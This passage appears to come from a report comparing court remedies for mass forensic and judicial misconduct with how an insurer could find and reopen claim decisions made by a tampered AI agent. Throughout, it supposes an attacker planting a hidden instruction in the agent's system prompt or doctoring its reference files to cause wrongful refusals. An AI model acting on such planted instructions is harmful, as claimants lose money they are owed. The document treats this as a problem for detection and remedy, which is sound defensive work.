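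Relying on such assurances, the judge found in 2013 that the misconduct had begun in July 2012, and refused relief to people who had pleaded guilty earlier. In October 2014 a defence lawyer was allowed to inspect the evidence and found the papers. When the Supreme Judicial Court considered the matter in 2015, it still knew of only eight cases of tampering, so it declined to apply the presumption from *Scott* and told the state to investigate properly. In 2017 another judge, Richard Carey, held that two assistant attorneys general had committed a fraud on the court.

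District attorneys agreed to dismiss more than 8,000 cases in which Farak had signed the certificate, and a justice dismissed them in April 2018. The remaining cases relied on samples that other chemists had tested. Carey had found nothing wrong with those chemists' analyses, and the parties disagreed about how many of these cases to dismiss.

| Who proposed it | Other chemists' tests to include |
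|---|---|
| Defence side | All of them during Farak's time at Amherst |
| District attorneys | None |
| Attorney general | Those from June 2012 to January 2013, with review under the 2017 protocol |
| The court's decision, 2018 | Methamphetamine tests during Farak's time at Amherst, and all tests from January 2009 until the laboratory closed |

The court decided which cases to include based on what Farak had tampered with and when. Until the end of 2008, the only misconduct in evidence was her theft of the methamphetamine standard. The court saw no evidence that this had affected her colleagues' tests for other drugs, so it included only the methamphetamine cases among those they had tested in that period. From 2009 she was interfering with many kinds of samples and records, so the court included every case, regardless of which analyst had signed the drug certificate.

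Farak had testified that she left her colleagues' samples alone until the summer of 2012, and the attorney general's proposal relied on that date. The court didn't trust it, because Carey had already rejected parts of her testimony and investigators could not match three thefts she described in detail to any sample in the laboratory's database. The court instead used a date about three and a half years earlier, when her drug use had got out of control.

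An agent's reference documents are shared, like the laboratory's standards. If an intruder doctors a price list that three agents use, the insurer has to review every decision that relied on the list, whichever agent made it.

The court also chose a stronger remedy than in the Dookhan cases because of the prosecutors' conduct. It had reserved dismissal with prejudice for misconduct so deliberate that a new trial would not be an adequate response. At Amherst, government lawyers had hidden evidence from defendants and misled a judge, and the court wanted to deter others from doing the same. It dismissed all the cases in the wider group with prejudice, without asking any defendant to show that the tampering had affected their case.

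### 27,000 breath tests

The breath-test scandal began with the lack of a written calibration procedure. In June 2011 Massachusetts police started using a new device, the Alcotest 9510, and a small office in the state police laboratory had to calibrate and certify each one every year. Justice Gaziano wrote for the court in *Commonwealth v. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023) that the office passed the method on by word of mouth for more than three years.

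When hundreds of defendants challenged the device, a judge ordered the office to hand over all its calibration worksheets. It produced 1,976, of which 11 recorded failures, and withheld another 432, all of which recorded failures. The failure rate was about 0.6% in the worksheets the judge saw and 18% in the complete set. The office's supervising scientist considered the failed worksheets irrelevant because no device went into use until it had passed.

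In February 2017, the judge ruled that tests on devices calibrated before mid-September 2014 were presumptively unreliable. Prosecutors could still use a result if they proved that the particular device had been properly calibrated. People outside the office first learned of the missing worksheets that August, during a hearing on this question. In 2019 the judge extended the period until the office could show that it had reformed, which it did by 18 April 2019. The excluded period therefore ran from the first day the device was in use to the day the office's reform was confirmed.

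About 27,000 people had lost cases that involved one of these tests. One of them, Lindsey Hallinan, had a reading of 0.23%, when the legal limit is 0.08%. After her lawyer told her that the reading made her case unwinnable, she admitted in 2013 that there was enough evidence to convict her, which the court treats like a guilty plea. A judge later refused to let her withdraw the admission because she had never asked for the calibration records, and so could not connect the office's misconduct to her own case.

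The Supreme Judicial Court reversed that decision in April 2023. It applied the approach from *Scott* to everyone who had taken a test on the device during the excluded period. These defendants did not have to prove misconduct, and prosecutors could not use the breath result at any new trial. But each defendant still had to show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty.

Some lawyers had urged the court to dismiss all the drink-driving cases, as it had dismissed the drug cases at Amherst. The court explained that a drug conviction requires proof that the substance was an illegal drug, and prosecutors usually have little other evidence of that without a laboratory result. They can often prove drink-driving with a police officer's observations, a failed balance test or the driver's own words. An insurer could similarly separate claims refused solely because of a doctored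 fraud database from those whose files also show a lapsed policy.

The court repeated its promise of no harsher sentence, but with an exception that applied to Hallinan herself. Because she had an earlier conviction in New York, the law required at least 30 days' confinement, and the judge in 2013 had imposed none. Her original sentence was therefore unlawfully light, so the promise didn't cover her. She had won the right to a new trial, but it could lead to a harsher sentence, so the court gave her the chance to withdraw her request.

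Even the boundary of the class is slightly uncertain. The opinion as first issued covers tests taken between 1 June 2011 and 18 April 2019. Later rulings quote a version that covers tests on devices "last calibrated and certified prior to April 18, 2019", which could include a test in May 2019 on a device certified that March. Silvia (2023) points out in *Breath Test Litigation Update* that the court also did not decide what should happen to cases involving the previous model, the Alcotest 7110. Silvia, who was one of the state's lead lawyers in the litigation, thought it unlikely that the office's problems began only in 2011.

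### What individual review looked like afterwards

Since 2023, judges have had to decide whether each person would have gone to trial without the breath result. In the most useful guide, *Commonwealth v. Charles Crump, Jr* (2025), the Massachusetts Appeals Court told judges to look at the remaining evidence, such as a crash, slurred speech or failed sobriety tests, and at how good a deal the defendant got by pleading guilty. They should also consider how firmly the original lawyer now says the advice would have been different; Crump's lawyer wrote only that it "may have" been.

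Prosecutors can no longer use the breath reading to prove that a defendant was drunk, but it can still help the defendant undo a guilty plea. The higher the reading, the more likely it is that the defendant pleaded guilty because of it, and the stronger the argument for undoing the plea.

Courts don't decide these cases on the reading alone. In the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth v. D.H.* (2025), the defendant's reading was 0.23%, the same as Hallinan's. But he had driven into the front of a house and broken a gas connection, and he admitted that he had been drinking. He argued that the court should reverse all such convictions automatically, and did not try to show that he would have gone to trial. The judges refused, and called his case an excellent example of why defendants have to show that the misconduct mattered.

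Other defendants succeeded with lower readings. Joseph Schnupp had a reading of 0.18%, had staggered out of his truck, and had told police he thought he was "around a 'point one.'" In the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth v. Joseph E. Schnupp, Third* (2024), the judges let him withdraw his admission because the other evidence was similar to the evidence against Hallinan. The lack of a statement from his original lawyer would normally weaken a case like his, but the judges didn't hold it against him because years had passed before he learned of the misconduct, from a notice in February 2021.

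Mark Griswold fell off his motorcycle, forgot that he had already handed over his licence, and had an alcohol reading of 0.20%. In a handwritten note, a judge refused to overturn his conviction, saying the police report was enough to convict him. The Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed that decision in *Commonwealth v. Mark A. Griswold* (2025). It asked whether he might reasonably have gone to trial, and hospital records of a leg and hip problem gave him an explanation for failing the walking test.

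In *Commonwealth v. Maryellen Vesprini* (2024), the Massachusetts Appeals Court rejected the defendant's appeal. Her breath-test readings were only about 0.10%, and police had seen her driving without headlights and straddling lanes. She had gained a lot by settling the case on her first day in court, including an early chance of a restricted driving licence. Her lawyer had told her in a worksheet that morning that the breath test might be excluded at trial.

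Courts had to redo some of the work because judges skipped steps. Crump's judge allowed his request without hearing evidence, and the appeal court sent the case back for a hearing. In the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth vs. Raymond Melvin* (2025), the judge had refused a request after the prosecution replied, without holding a hearing or making the necessary findings, and the court set that decision aside too. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) upheld a refusal in the case of a driver who had hit a guardrail, where the judge who took the original plea had heard evidence before deciding.

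These appeals don't reveal how often defendants succeed, because prosecutors and defendants don't appeal the easy cases, but they do show how much work a single decision can require. Griswold made two requests and went to the appeal court before he won the right to start again, nearly 11 years after his plea. An insurer that had to review its 810 refusals in a similar way would be better off paying many of the smaller claims.

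### How the courts drew the line, and how long it took

In all three scandals, the courts defined the affected group by facts that clerks could look up, without first deciding whether any particular test was wrong.

| Scandal | What placed a case in the group | What the defendant still had to show | Time from discovery to relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton laboratory | Dookhan's signature on the certificate, before the plea or trial verdict | That her misconduct mattered to the plea or verdict, unless prosecutors dropped the case | 4 years 8 months, from her confession to the mass dismissals |
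| Amherst laboratory | Farak's signature; or the substance, methamphetamine; or a test date from 2009 | Nothing | 5 years 3 months, from her arrest to the first mass dismissals |
| Breath tests | The device, and the date of the test or of its last certification | That he or she might well have gone to trial | 5 years 8 months, from the discovery of the missing worksheets to the presumption |

For an insurer, the signature corresponds to the agent that made the decision, the substance to the reference document the agent used, and the device to the configuration version. Each of these needs a date. With a provenance record, the insurer could search for any of them in an afternoon, whereas Massachusetts took nearly four years just to list the Hinton defendants.

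## When should a decision be presumed tainted, and who must prove otherwise?

When nobody can tell whether tampering changed a decision, the side with the burden of proof loses. The defendants whose drug samples Dookhan tested faced this problem, and the insurer's claimants would too. Assigning the burden can therefore decide thousands of cases before anyone reviews them individually.

Suppose a claimant asks the insurer to pay a claim that the agent refused during the exposure window. The insurer could apply any of four rules, listed here from weakest to strongest.

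| Rule | What the claimant must show | What the insurer may answer |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant proves harm | The tampering affected this refusal and changed the result | Anything |
| Rebuttable presumption | The refusal belongs to the suspect group | Evidence that the tampering did not affect this refusal |
| Conclusive presumption | The refusal belongs to the suspect group | Only that untainted evidence justifies the refusal |
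| Automatic annulment | The compromised agent made the decision | Nothing, though it may decide the claim again |

Both presumptions treat a candidate decision as affected without requiring proof about that particular decision. A court can also presume one fact and require proof of another. In *Scott*, the Massachusetts court conclusively presumed Dookhan's misconduct but still required defendants to show that it had influenced their pleas.

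### A Texas chemist and a presumption that went too far

Jonathan Salvador tested drugs for the Texas Department of Public Safety for six years and worked on 4,944 cases. In January 2012, he was found to have used the evidence in one case to support his result in another. A second instance of dry labbing, from 2009, was discovered later.

At first the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals granted relief in every Salvador case that reached it. The court began with a man whose sample no longer existed, so nobody could retest it, and then extended the rule to people whose samples were still in storage.

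In Leroy Coty's case, the lower court recommended relief because the earlier rulings required it, even though it found no sign that Salvador had mishandled the sample. Police had found a bag of cocaine in a cereal box in Coty's car after a dog alerted them to it, and a field test was positive. Another chemist retested the bag 31 months after Salvador, using two methods, and both identified cocaine. The bag weighed 485.88 grams, about 11 grams less than Salvador had recorded, which the court attributed to evaporation.

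The higher court then withdrew its decision in Coty's favour and reconsidered the rule. Hervey (2014), in *Ex parte Leroy Edward Coty*, wrote for a unanimous court that a prisoner must ordinarily prove both that the evidence in their own case was false and that it mattered to the conviction or sentence. Proving that the evidence was false would be an "almost insurmountable burden" for Salvador's defendants. Texas courts would therefore infer that a test was false if the prisoner met five conditions, which have rough counterparts for an insurer.

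| Condition in *Coty* | Counterpart for the insurer |
|---|---|
| The technician worked for the state | The agent worked for the insurer |
| The technician committed intentional misconduct several times in other cases | Reviewers have found several altered decisions |
| The same technician worked on this case | The same altered configuration was in force |
| The misconduct was of a kind that would have affected this evidence | The tampering could have affected this kind of claim |
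| The technician handled this evidence at roughly the time of the other misconduct | The decision falls within the exposure window |

Once a prisoner meets these conditions, the state must show that the technician committed no such misconduct in that case. The prisoner must still show that the test mattered. Hervey expected prosecutors to struggle to rule out misconduct but to win many cases on whether the test mattered. In a separate opinion, Price (2014) agreed that the old blanket presumption had been a mistake.

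When the lower court applied the new test to Coty's case, the judge recommended refusing relief, according to the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals' second *Ex parte Coty* ruling of 2014. The court also refused relief to another defendant in a Salvador case, although prosecutors had at first agreed to it. Newell, in *Ex parte Owens*, noted that the errors investigators had found in two of Salvador's marijuana cases did not involve dry labbing. Resch (2022) reports that the court has since extended the inference beyond laboratories to police officers with a proven history of falsifying evidence in drug cases.

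An insurer should relax the second condition. When its engineers first find a hidden instruction, reviewers won't have identified any altered decisions, and claimants can't find them. But the instruction is already good evidence of what somebody wanted the agent to do.

Shifting the burden of proof also gives insurers a reason to keep good records. An insurer with a full provenance record could clear many refusals with little work by showing that the agent never opened the doctored file. If the insurer had deleted its logs, it would have to pay the claims or decide them again.

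### Evidence that nobody may defend

West Virginia went further with Fred Zain, a state police serologist who tested blood and other body fluids. In 1987 his testimony helped convict Glen Dale Woodall of sexual assault, and Woodall received a sentence of 203 to 335 years. DNA testing later proved he could not have been the attacker, and the state settled his lawsuit for $1 million.

The state police then audited Zain's work themselves, using two auditors, one of whom had founded the serology division. Their superintendent told a prosecutor in November 1992 that none of Zain's cases needed further action. But within five months, an investigation under a retired judge, with experts from Florida and Los Angeles, found that Zain had, among other things, altered laboratory records and reported tests on several items when he had tested only one.

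*In the Matter of an Investigation of the West Virginia State Police* (Miller, 1993) adopted the investigation's finding that any evidence Zain had ever offered in a criminal case was invalid as a matter of law. Prosecutors could not argue that a particular test had been sound. A judge would set aside Zain's evidence and overturn the conviction if the rest was not enough to convict. If the rest was enough, the state's existing rule required the judge to consider whether the bad evidence had prejudiced the jury.

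This check for independent support is strict. Under it, the insurer would have to ignore even the agent's stated reasons. West Virginia also sought new evidence by requiring prisoners who wanted relief to agree to a state-funded DNA test, which could either confirm their guilt or clear them.

The court set a stricter test for people who had pleaded guilty. They had to show that they knew of Zain's results before the plea, and that letting the plea stand would be a manifest injustice.

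A conclusive presumption can also help when it is unclear when the misconduct began. Investigators began with records from 1986 to 1989, which listed 133 cases where Zain had made a positive identification, and then learned that he had run the division since as early as 1979. The ruling covered evidence he had offered at any time, so nobody had to prove when he began to cheat.

The court did not extend the presumption to Zain's colleagues. *In Re Investigation of the West Virginia State Police Crime Laboratory* (Miller, 1994) found no pattern of intentional misconduct among them that would justify a systematic review, and a 2006 opinion by Justice Maynard confirmed that their reports were exempt.

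### A judge who took the money

From 2003 to May 2008, Mark Ciavarella ran the juvenile court in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, and regularly sent children to two private detention centres. A co-owner of the centres admitted paying Ciavarella and a fellow judge more than $2.8 million. Ciavarella presided over more than 6,500 cases, according to state data compiled by the Juvenile Law Center, which represented the children.

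In October 2009 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court set aside every finding of delinquency he had made in those years, along with the agreed orders known as consent decrees. The ruling applied whether or not the child had a lawyer or had gone to one of the centres. The court wrote that it could not "have any confidence" that he had decided any of the cases fairly.

The main precedent is *In re McFall* (1992). A Philadelphia judge accepted $300 from a union official and then became an FBI informant while still hearing criminal cases. The local district attorney might later decide whether to prosecute her, so she had a reason to please the office whose cases she was judging. The court held that the appearance of partiality was enough to justify new proceedings for defendants whose cases she had heard during that period, without asking whether she had favoured anyone.

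Grim (2009), the investigator in Luzerne, thought in *Third Interim Report and Recommendations of the Special Master* that *McFall* plainly covered the children whom Ciavarella had sent to the two centres, but called it a "close question" whether it covered everyone else. Grim recommended setting the other cases aside anyway, under the court's general power to do justice and because lawyers on both sides agreed. Luzerne is therefore a weaker guide to what a court would do if the organisation opposed setting its decisions aside.

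Grim also read transcripts of 38 hearings at which children had no lawyer. In 35 of them, nobody mentioned the right to one. Grim concluded that no child without a lawyer had validly given up that right in the whole period, although the sample was small and included no transcripts from 2003 or 2004. The yearly counts of children without a lawyer add up to 1,866.

After setting a decision aside, the court also had to decide whether prosecutors could start again. It barred new proceedings if the child had gone without a lawyer or been sent to one of the centres. It also barred them for children who had completed their sentences, because new hearings would help neither the children nor the victims. In the remaining cases, the district attorney had 30 days to name any worth pursuing. By March 2010 the court had ordered all the cases dismissed with prejudice, according to the Juvenile Law Center.

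### Is a tampered agent a bad test or a bribed judge?

American courts distinguish ordinary trial mistakes from structural errors, which affect the framework of the trial itself. A biased judge is a standard example. In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a defendant who objects to a structural error at the time and raises it on direct appeal gets relief without any inquiry into whether it caused harm. One reason is that the effect of such an error can be impossible to establish, because nobody can rerun the same trial with an unbiased judge and compare the verdicts.

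A doctored price list is more like a bad laboratory test. The agent follows its proper instructions but works from a false figure, which reviewers can remove before assessing what remains. A hidden line in the system prompt is closer to bribery because it can affect how the agent handles everything in the file, so the agent's reasons for a refusal are poor evidence that the refusal was right.

But engineers may be able to read the instruction planted in an agent, and they can rerun the claim under the clean configuration, neither of which is possible with a judge. If the insurer has kept the old inputs and versions, it can often estimate the effect of the tampering, which weakens the argument for automatic annulment. If it has deleted them, its position is much closer to that of the Pennsylvania court.

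The tampering may also be narrow. If it concerned only outside repair firms, whether to presume that the 57,000 claims naming no such firm are tainted is a close question, like the one Grim faced. Ciavarella's case was different because the transcripts showed him ignoring children's rights even when he didn't send the child to one of the centres that paid him.

The Pennsylvania court was concerned with impartiality as well as accuracy, since even a child who had committed the offence was entitled to an impartial judge. An insurance customer is mainly entitled to the right amount of money, so a correct refusal by a compromised agent does less harm. An agent that decides on welfare benefits or prison release is closer to a judge, so the people it decides about have a good argument for a new decision even if the answer is likely to be the same.

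If someone tampered with the system prompt of the insurer's agent, it seems best to presume conclusively that the agent's reasoning was tainted and to decide the claims again from the original documents. If someone doctored a file, a rebuttable presumption is enough, provided the logs show which claims used that file.

### The case for leaving decisions alone

Legal systems also have good reasons to let some doubtful decisions stand. Under the doctrine of harmless error, a court doesn't reverse a verdict over a mistake that made no difference to it. The refusal of Claim B would stand on this ground because the policy had lapsed. Without such a doctrine, the insurer would have to pay people who had no cover just because the agent had also read a false note about their garage.

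Finality, the principle that disputes must end at some point, protects people who have relied on a decision. It carries more weight when a complaint comes late. In *Weaver*, the defence lawyer did not object when the trial court closed jury selection to the public. The defendant later raised the closure as a complaint about the lawyer, and so lost the automatic relief that a timely objection would have brought. The court explained that "finality concerns are far more pronounced" in such a case, as quoted in the ABA Journal.

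The insurer's claimants have a better excuse for objecting late, because they could not object to an instruction they had never seen. The case for letting a decision stand is stronger when someone received a wrongful payment in good faith and has spent it.

Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials acted properly until somebody produces clear evidence otherwise. English courts have long made a similar assumption about computers. For the insurer, the presumption would matter most for the 36,000 decisions from before the oldest altered backup, because they would be presumed sound instead of suspect, as the rule for faulty instruments would have it.

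A private insurer has no special claim to that benefit of the doubt, because it is not a public official. It could still apply a weaker rule to those 36,000 decisions, such as reopening refusals only on request until it finds signs of earlier tampering.

Under the de facto officer doctrine, courts uphold the past acts of an official whose appointment later turns out to be invalid. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the doctrine to a fear of the chaos that would follow if people could challenge everything such an official had done. In the 1890s, the court had used it to uphold the acts of judges whose temporary assignments to other districts were open to question.

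The court refused to apply the doctrine to Ryder, a member of the Coast Guard convicted of drug offences. Two of the three judges on his appeal panel had not been validly appointed, and he had objected before they ruled. The court held that he was entitled to a hearing before a properly appointed panel. It gave little weight to the fear of chaos because the problem affected only seven to ten pending cases. An organisation with 60,000 doubtful decisions could argue more convincingly that reopening them would cause chaos.

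In November 2025 a U.S. federal judge dismissed the charges against James Comey, a former FBI director, because the prosecutor who obtained them had been unlawfully appointed. In *United States of America v. James B. Comey, Jr*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected the de facto officer defence. It also refused to treat the error as harmless, because that prosecutor alone had presented the case to the grand jury.

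The attorney general had tried to save the charges by approving the prosecutor's work afterwards. The court held that her approval came too late, and that she could not approve an act she had no power to authorise when it took place. The judge had also questioned how she could have reviewed the grand jury proceedings before the government had the full transcript. A manager who signed a blanket approval of the agent's 60,000 decisions would likewise raise the question of how they could have reviewed them all.

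The dismissal was without prejudice, to put Comey back where he had been before the charges. On appeal, the government argued that any "paperwork mistake" had harmed nobody and had since been cured (Burnson, 2026). Law360 reported that two of the three appeal judges at the September 2026 hearing appeared to think the appointment doomed the case. Critics think that voiding every act of a wrongly appointed official is too rigid. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation faults an earlier ruling, which the judge in Comey's case cited, for disregarding a 1976 Supreme Court decision that let such acts stand.

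The de facto officer doctrine fits a tampered agent only loosely. A de facto officer has a faulty appointment but may decide every case honestly. Here the insurer did authorise its agent, and the problem is how the agent decided claims. The doctrine would fit much better if an employee had switched the agent to a newer model without the required approval. The insurer would then have no reason to reverse the agent's decisions unless the new model had decided claims differently from the old one.

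### Two rules for weighing the costs

Comparing expected costs can help an insurer decide how many files to open, since the legal rules don't set a number. Let p be the chance that the tampering altered a decision, L the loss from leaving an altered decision in place, and r the cost of reviewing a decision.

If a review can tell whether a decision was altered, the insurer should reopen the decision when p × L > r. Here p × L is the average loss from leaving the decision in place, and r is the cost of the review, which the insurer pays whether or not it finds a mistake.

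Sometimes reviewers can't tell whether a decision was sound, perhaps because the claimant's photographs no longer exist. The insurer then has to set the decision aside or let it stand, and either choice may be wrong. Let p be the probability that the decision was unsound, L the loss from letting an unsound decision stand, and D the loss from undoing a sound one. The insurer should set the decision aside when p × L > (1 − p) × D.

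Suppose L is £2,000, r is £50 and D is £1,000. Review is worthwhile if p is above 2.5%, and setting a decision aside without review is worthwhile if p is above one in three. The result depends heavily on how the insurer groups the claims.

| Group | Claims | p | p × L | Reopen, at £50 each? | (1 − p) × D | Set aside if review can't tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims in the window | 60,000 | 2% | £40 | No | £980 | No |
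| All refusals | 13,200 | 9% | £182 | Yes | £909 | No |
| Claims naming an outside firm | 3,000 | 40% | £800 | Yes | £600 | Yes |
| Refusals naming an outside firm | 1,800 | 67% | £1,333 | Yes | £333 | Yes |

Reviewing all 60,000 claims would cost £3 million and prevent £2.4 million of losses. Reviewing only the 3,000 that name an outside firm would prevent the same losses for £150,000. Even if the insurer knew only that the instruction caused refusals, it could skip the claims it had paid and review the other 13,200 for £660,000. The full group fails the first test mainly because it includes so many claims that the tampering could not have harmed.

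If a review would work, it can be a better choice than annulment even for a group that passes the second test. Paying all 1,800 refusals that name an outside firm would waste an average of £333 per refusal on bad claims, whereas reviewing them would cost £50 each. With these figures, paying without review is cheaper only if p is above 95%. For very small claims, where paying a bad one cost only £60, the average waste would be £20 per refusal, and the insurer would save money by paying the whole group.

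### Unknown odds and other people's losses

The insurer doesn't know p when the compromise is discovered, and early estimates can mislead. In Texas, the lower court put Salvador's error rate below 2%, based on seven corrections and 440 retested cases. Hervey pointed out in a footnote that four of the seven came from a separate batch of unknown size. Only three came from the 440, a rate of about 0.7%.

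Misconduct also does not always produce a wrong result. Salvador is known to have faked his work on two samples, and both turned out to contain the drug he reported. If p were the chance that he had cheated, it would be 100% for those samples, even though neither result was wrong. The insurer needs the chance that the tampering changed the result, which may be much lower than the chance that the agent read the tampered text.

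One practical answer is to reverse the first rule and require the insurer to show that p is below 2.5% before it closes the files, because it has the logs and the money for a sample and the claimants have neither. If the insurer can't rule out a higher figure, the review goes ahead.

A harder problem is that the insurer pays r while the claimants bear most of L. Suppose one in 20 of the wrongly refused claimants would complain and get their £2,000. For claims that name an outside firm, the insurer's expected loss from doing nothing is then only £40 per claim, less than the £50 cost of review. A manager who considered only the company's accounts would not review even those 3,000 claims, although a review would prevent losses 16 times its cost.

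Coty's lawyers similarly objected that the prosecutors' proposed test "unfairly shifts the burden from the party whose agent created the problem." The prosecutors replied that a single act of misconduct could undo decades of sound convictions. Both dangers are real, but the cost rules can balance them only if L includes the claimants' losses at full value. The insurer has little reason to include them in full unless a regulator or court requires it.

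Some losses are also very hard to put a figure on. One of Grim's transcripts covers an eighth-grade girl who pleaded guilty to a drug offence at school without a lawyer and without any mention of her right to one. Ciavarella asked a few questions, then sent her away until she learned her lesson. A welfare agency or prison service that used these rules would have to put a figure on such decisions, and whoever chose it would largely decide which cases were reviewed.

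## How can altered decisions be found by sampling and by running the cases again?

To apply the cost rules, the insurer needs to estimate p, the chance that the tampering altered a decision. Reviewing a random sample of claims will give a rough figure within days, but it can miss rare tampering completely. To find the individual altered decisions, the insurer can replay the old claims, running them again through the clean agent and comparing the results with the recorded decisions. Replay raises many false alarms because language models don't always give the same answer twice.

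### How many claims to check

Discovery sampling means drawing a random sample large enough to probably contain at least one bad item if bad items make up at least a given share of the whole. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, from the US government laboratory PNNL, applies the method to surfaces divided into small squares for testing.

If a share v of the decisions is altered, a randomly chosen decision has probability 1 − v of being unaltered, and a random sample of n decisions has probability (1 − v)ⁿ of containing only unaltered ones. The chance of finding at least one altered decision is therefore 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. American food inspectors use the same formula, set out in FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020).

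In the insurer's window, 2% of the decisions are altered. A sample of 150 claims has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one of them. The size of the window hardly matters, and the same sample would give nearly as good a chance in a window of 600,000.

Rare tampering is much harder to find. In the earlier case of an instruction that names only 12 claimants, a sample of n claims misses any given one of the 12 refusals with probability 1 − n/60,000, and misses all 12 with a probability of about (1 − n/60,000)¹². To bring that down to 5%, the insurer would have to review about 13,250 claims, more than a fifth of the total.

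Even if a random sample contains no altered decisions, there may be some among those not reviewed. If a share v of all decisions was altered, the chance that a sample of n includes none of them is about (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for v gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might think it never happened. If the insurer reviews 3,000 random claims and finds no altered decisions, the altered share could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 60 decisions in the whole window.

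Auditors of American health-care claims often begin with a small "probe" sample. In an example from Haney, an analyst checks 30 claims and may end the audit if no more than 5% of them contain errors. This saves effort on routine audits, but after a compromise it would probably end the investigation too soon. If 2% of decisions were altered, a sample of 30 would contain at most one altered decision about 88% of the time, so the insurer would usually stop.

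The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every altered decision. If reviewers catch only 70% of them, the sample has to grow from 150 to about 213. Reviewers will also find ordinary mistakes, because the agent sometimes refuses a good claim even with clean instructions. A second sample, of decisions made before the last known good date, shows how common those mistakes are. If 1% of decisions were wrong before the window and 3% during it, the tampering probably accounts for the difference, but the insurer would need far more than 150 claims from each period to be confident of that.

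### Sampling the right group

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, notes that a better-designed sample can meet the same objective with fewer items. The insurer can use a smaller sample by drawing it where altered decisions are common.

| Group | Claims | Share altered | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims in the window | 60,000 | 2% | 149 |
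| All refusals | 13,200 | 9% | 32 |
| Claims naming an outside firm | 3,000 | 40% | 6 |
| Refusals naming an outside firm | 1,800 | 67% | 3 |

An insurer that has recovered the planted instruction can learn at least its latest target. Without the text, the insurer can look for who gained, though this won't help if the motive was spite. If the aim was to make the agent pay out money, the payments should go mostly to a few bank accounts. If it was to take work away from outside repair firms, firms inside the network should have more work than before.

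The insurer can also look for groups whose outcomes shifted by comparing refusal rates before and during the window for each repair firm, broker, postcode and type of damage. Claims naming an outside firm would stand out. But in 200 such comparisons, about ten will look unusual by chance alone at the standard 1-in-20 level. The insurer therefore needs to check a fresh sample of files from any group that stands out before drawing a conclusion.

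If the insurer has no leads, it can sample a fixed number of claims from every group. Reviewing 59 claims per group gives it a 95% chance of finding at least one altered decision in any given group where 5% of decisions are altered. For 20 groups, that would take 1,180 reviews.

The insurer should also sample claims outside the groups it chooses. Checking six claims that name an outside firm can confirm the suspected target, but it provides no information about the other 57,000. If a sample of 300 of those contains no altered decisions, there could still be about 570 among the 57,000, by the rule of three.

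### Replaying a claim step by step

*NovaFabric* (2026) points out that software makers use "replay" to mean either reconstructing an old run from stored responses or running a live model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system of the first kind, which gets identical results every time by serving the model's recorded answers from the log. This lets an auditor establish what the agent did. To find out what a clean agent would have done, the insurer has to run the model again, because the recorded answers came from the tampered agent.

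To rerun the Hartley Motors claim, which the agent refused on day 150, engineers first freeze the inputs by assembling the invoice, photographs and policy record exactly as the agent received them. They keep the same order because order can change the outcome. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), reversing the order of the answer options changed the outcome for 38% to 73% of items in some of the small models, although repeating an audit with a different random shuffle changed only 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions.

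The engineers then restore the clean configuration, with the same model version and the notes that were in memory on day 150, except any that the tampering produced. They also disconnect the tools that act on the world. The agent can still issue a payment instruction, but a stand-in tool records it and no money moves.

Rerunning a case takes more care when the agent uses tools to look things up. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent queries its tools again, from a controlled replay, which uses frozen answers. A live rerun of the Hartley claim could go wrong because the customer's policy has lapsed since day 150. Frozen answers avoid this, but the clean agent may look up something the tampered agent never did, which would have no stored answer. The insurer needs a rule for such requests, such as fetching the record as it stood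 on day 150 or passing the claim to a person. It must also discard any frozen answer that came from a doctored database.

The engineers run the claim several times, resetting everything between attempts, and keep the record of each one. They then compare the results with the recorded decision. They must count a failed run as a failure, not as a decision. When Khatchadourian's software could not find a valid decision in a model's output, it entered the last option on the list, and the logs don't show where this happened. If an insurer's software entered "refuse" by default, every crash would seem to confirm the original refusal.

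An agent can also behave differently while reaching the same decision. One of Khatchadourian's agents reached the same decision in every trial on 84% of data-handling cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case it quarantined a faulty record all three times but called the tool for alerting a person only once. The insurer should therefore compare amounts paid and referrals to staff as well as the final label. It should leave out the agent's written explanation, because *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) identifies this as the most detailed but least reliable part of an agent's record.

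### False flags

Suppose the clean agent gives its usual answer 97% of the time and the opposite answer the other 3%. The insurer replays all 60,000 claims once. Of the 58,800 unaltered decisions, 3% come out differently by chance, which makes 1,764 false flags. Of the 1,200 altered decisions, the replay flags 97%, or 1,164, and misses 36. In total, the replay flags 2,928 claims, of which about 40% are altered.

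Repeating the runs shortens the list of flagged claims. In the table, each claim has three runs and stays flagged if at least two of them differ from the recorded decision.

| Method | Agent runs | Altered decisions flagged | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of each claim | 60,000 | 1,164 | 1,764 |
| One run of each claim, then two more if flagged | 65,856 | 1,163 | 104 |
| Three runs of each claim | 180,000 | 1,197 | 156 |

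Running only the flagged claims again removes 94% of the false flags with about a tenth more computing. At £50 a review, that saves about £83,000 of staff time. Running every claim three times finds another 34 altered decisions but takes 114,000 more runs. That may still be worthwhile, since a run usually costs much less than a human review.

These figures assume that all claims are equally unstable, but in practice a few cases cause most of the variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers many times. On average, each model changed its verdict about 14% of the time, but it never did so on roughly three in ten questions and did so about half the time on the least stable ones.

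Suppose the insurer's 3% comes entirely from claims like that, with 6% of claims being coin-flips and the rest getting the same decision every time. Running every claim three times would then leave all 1,764 false flags in place, because the majority of three coin-flips is as random as a single flip.

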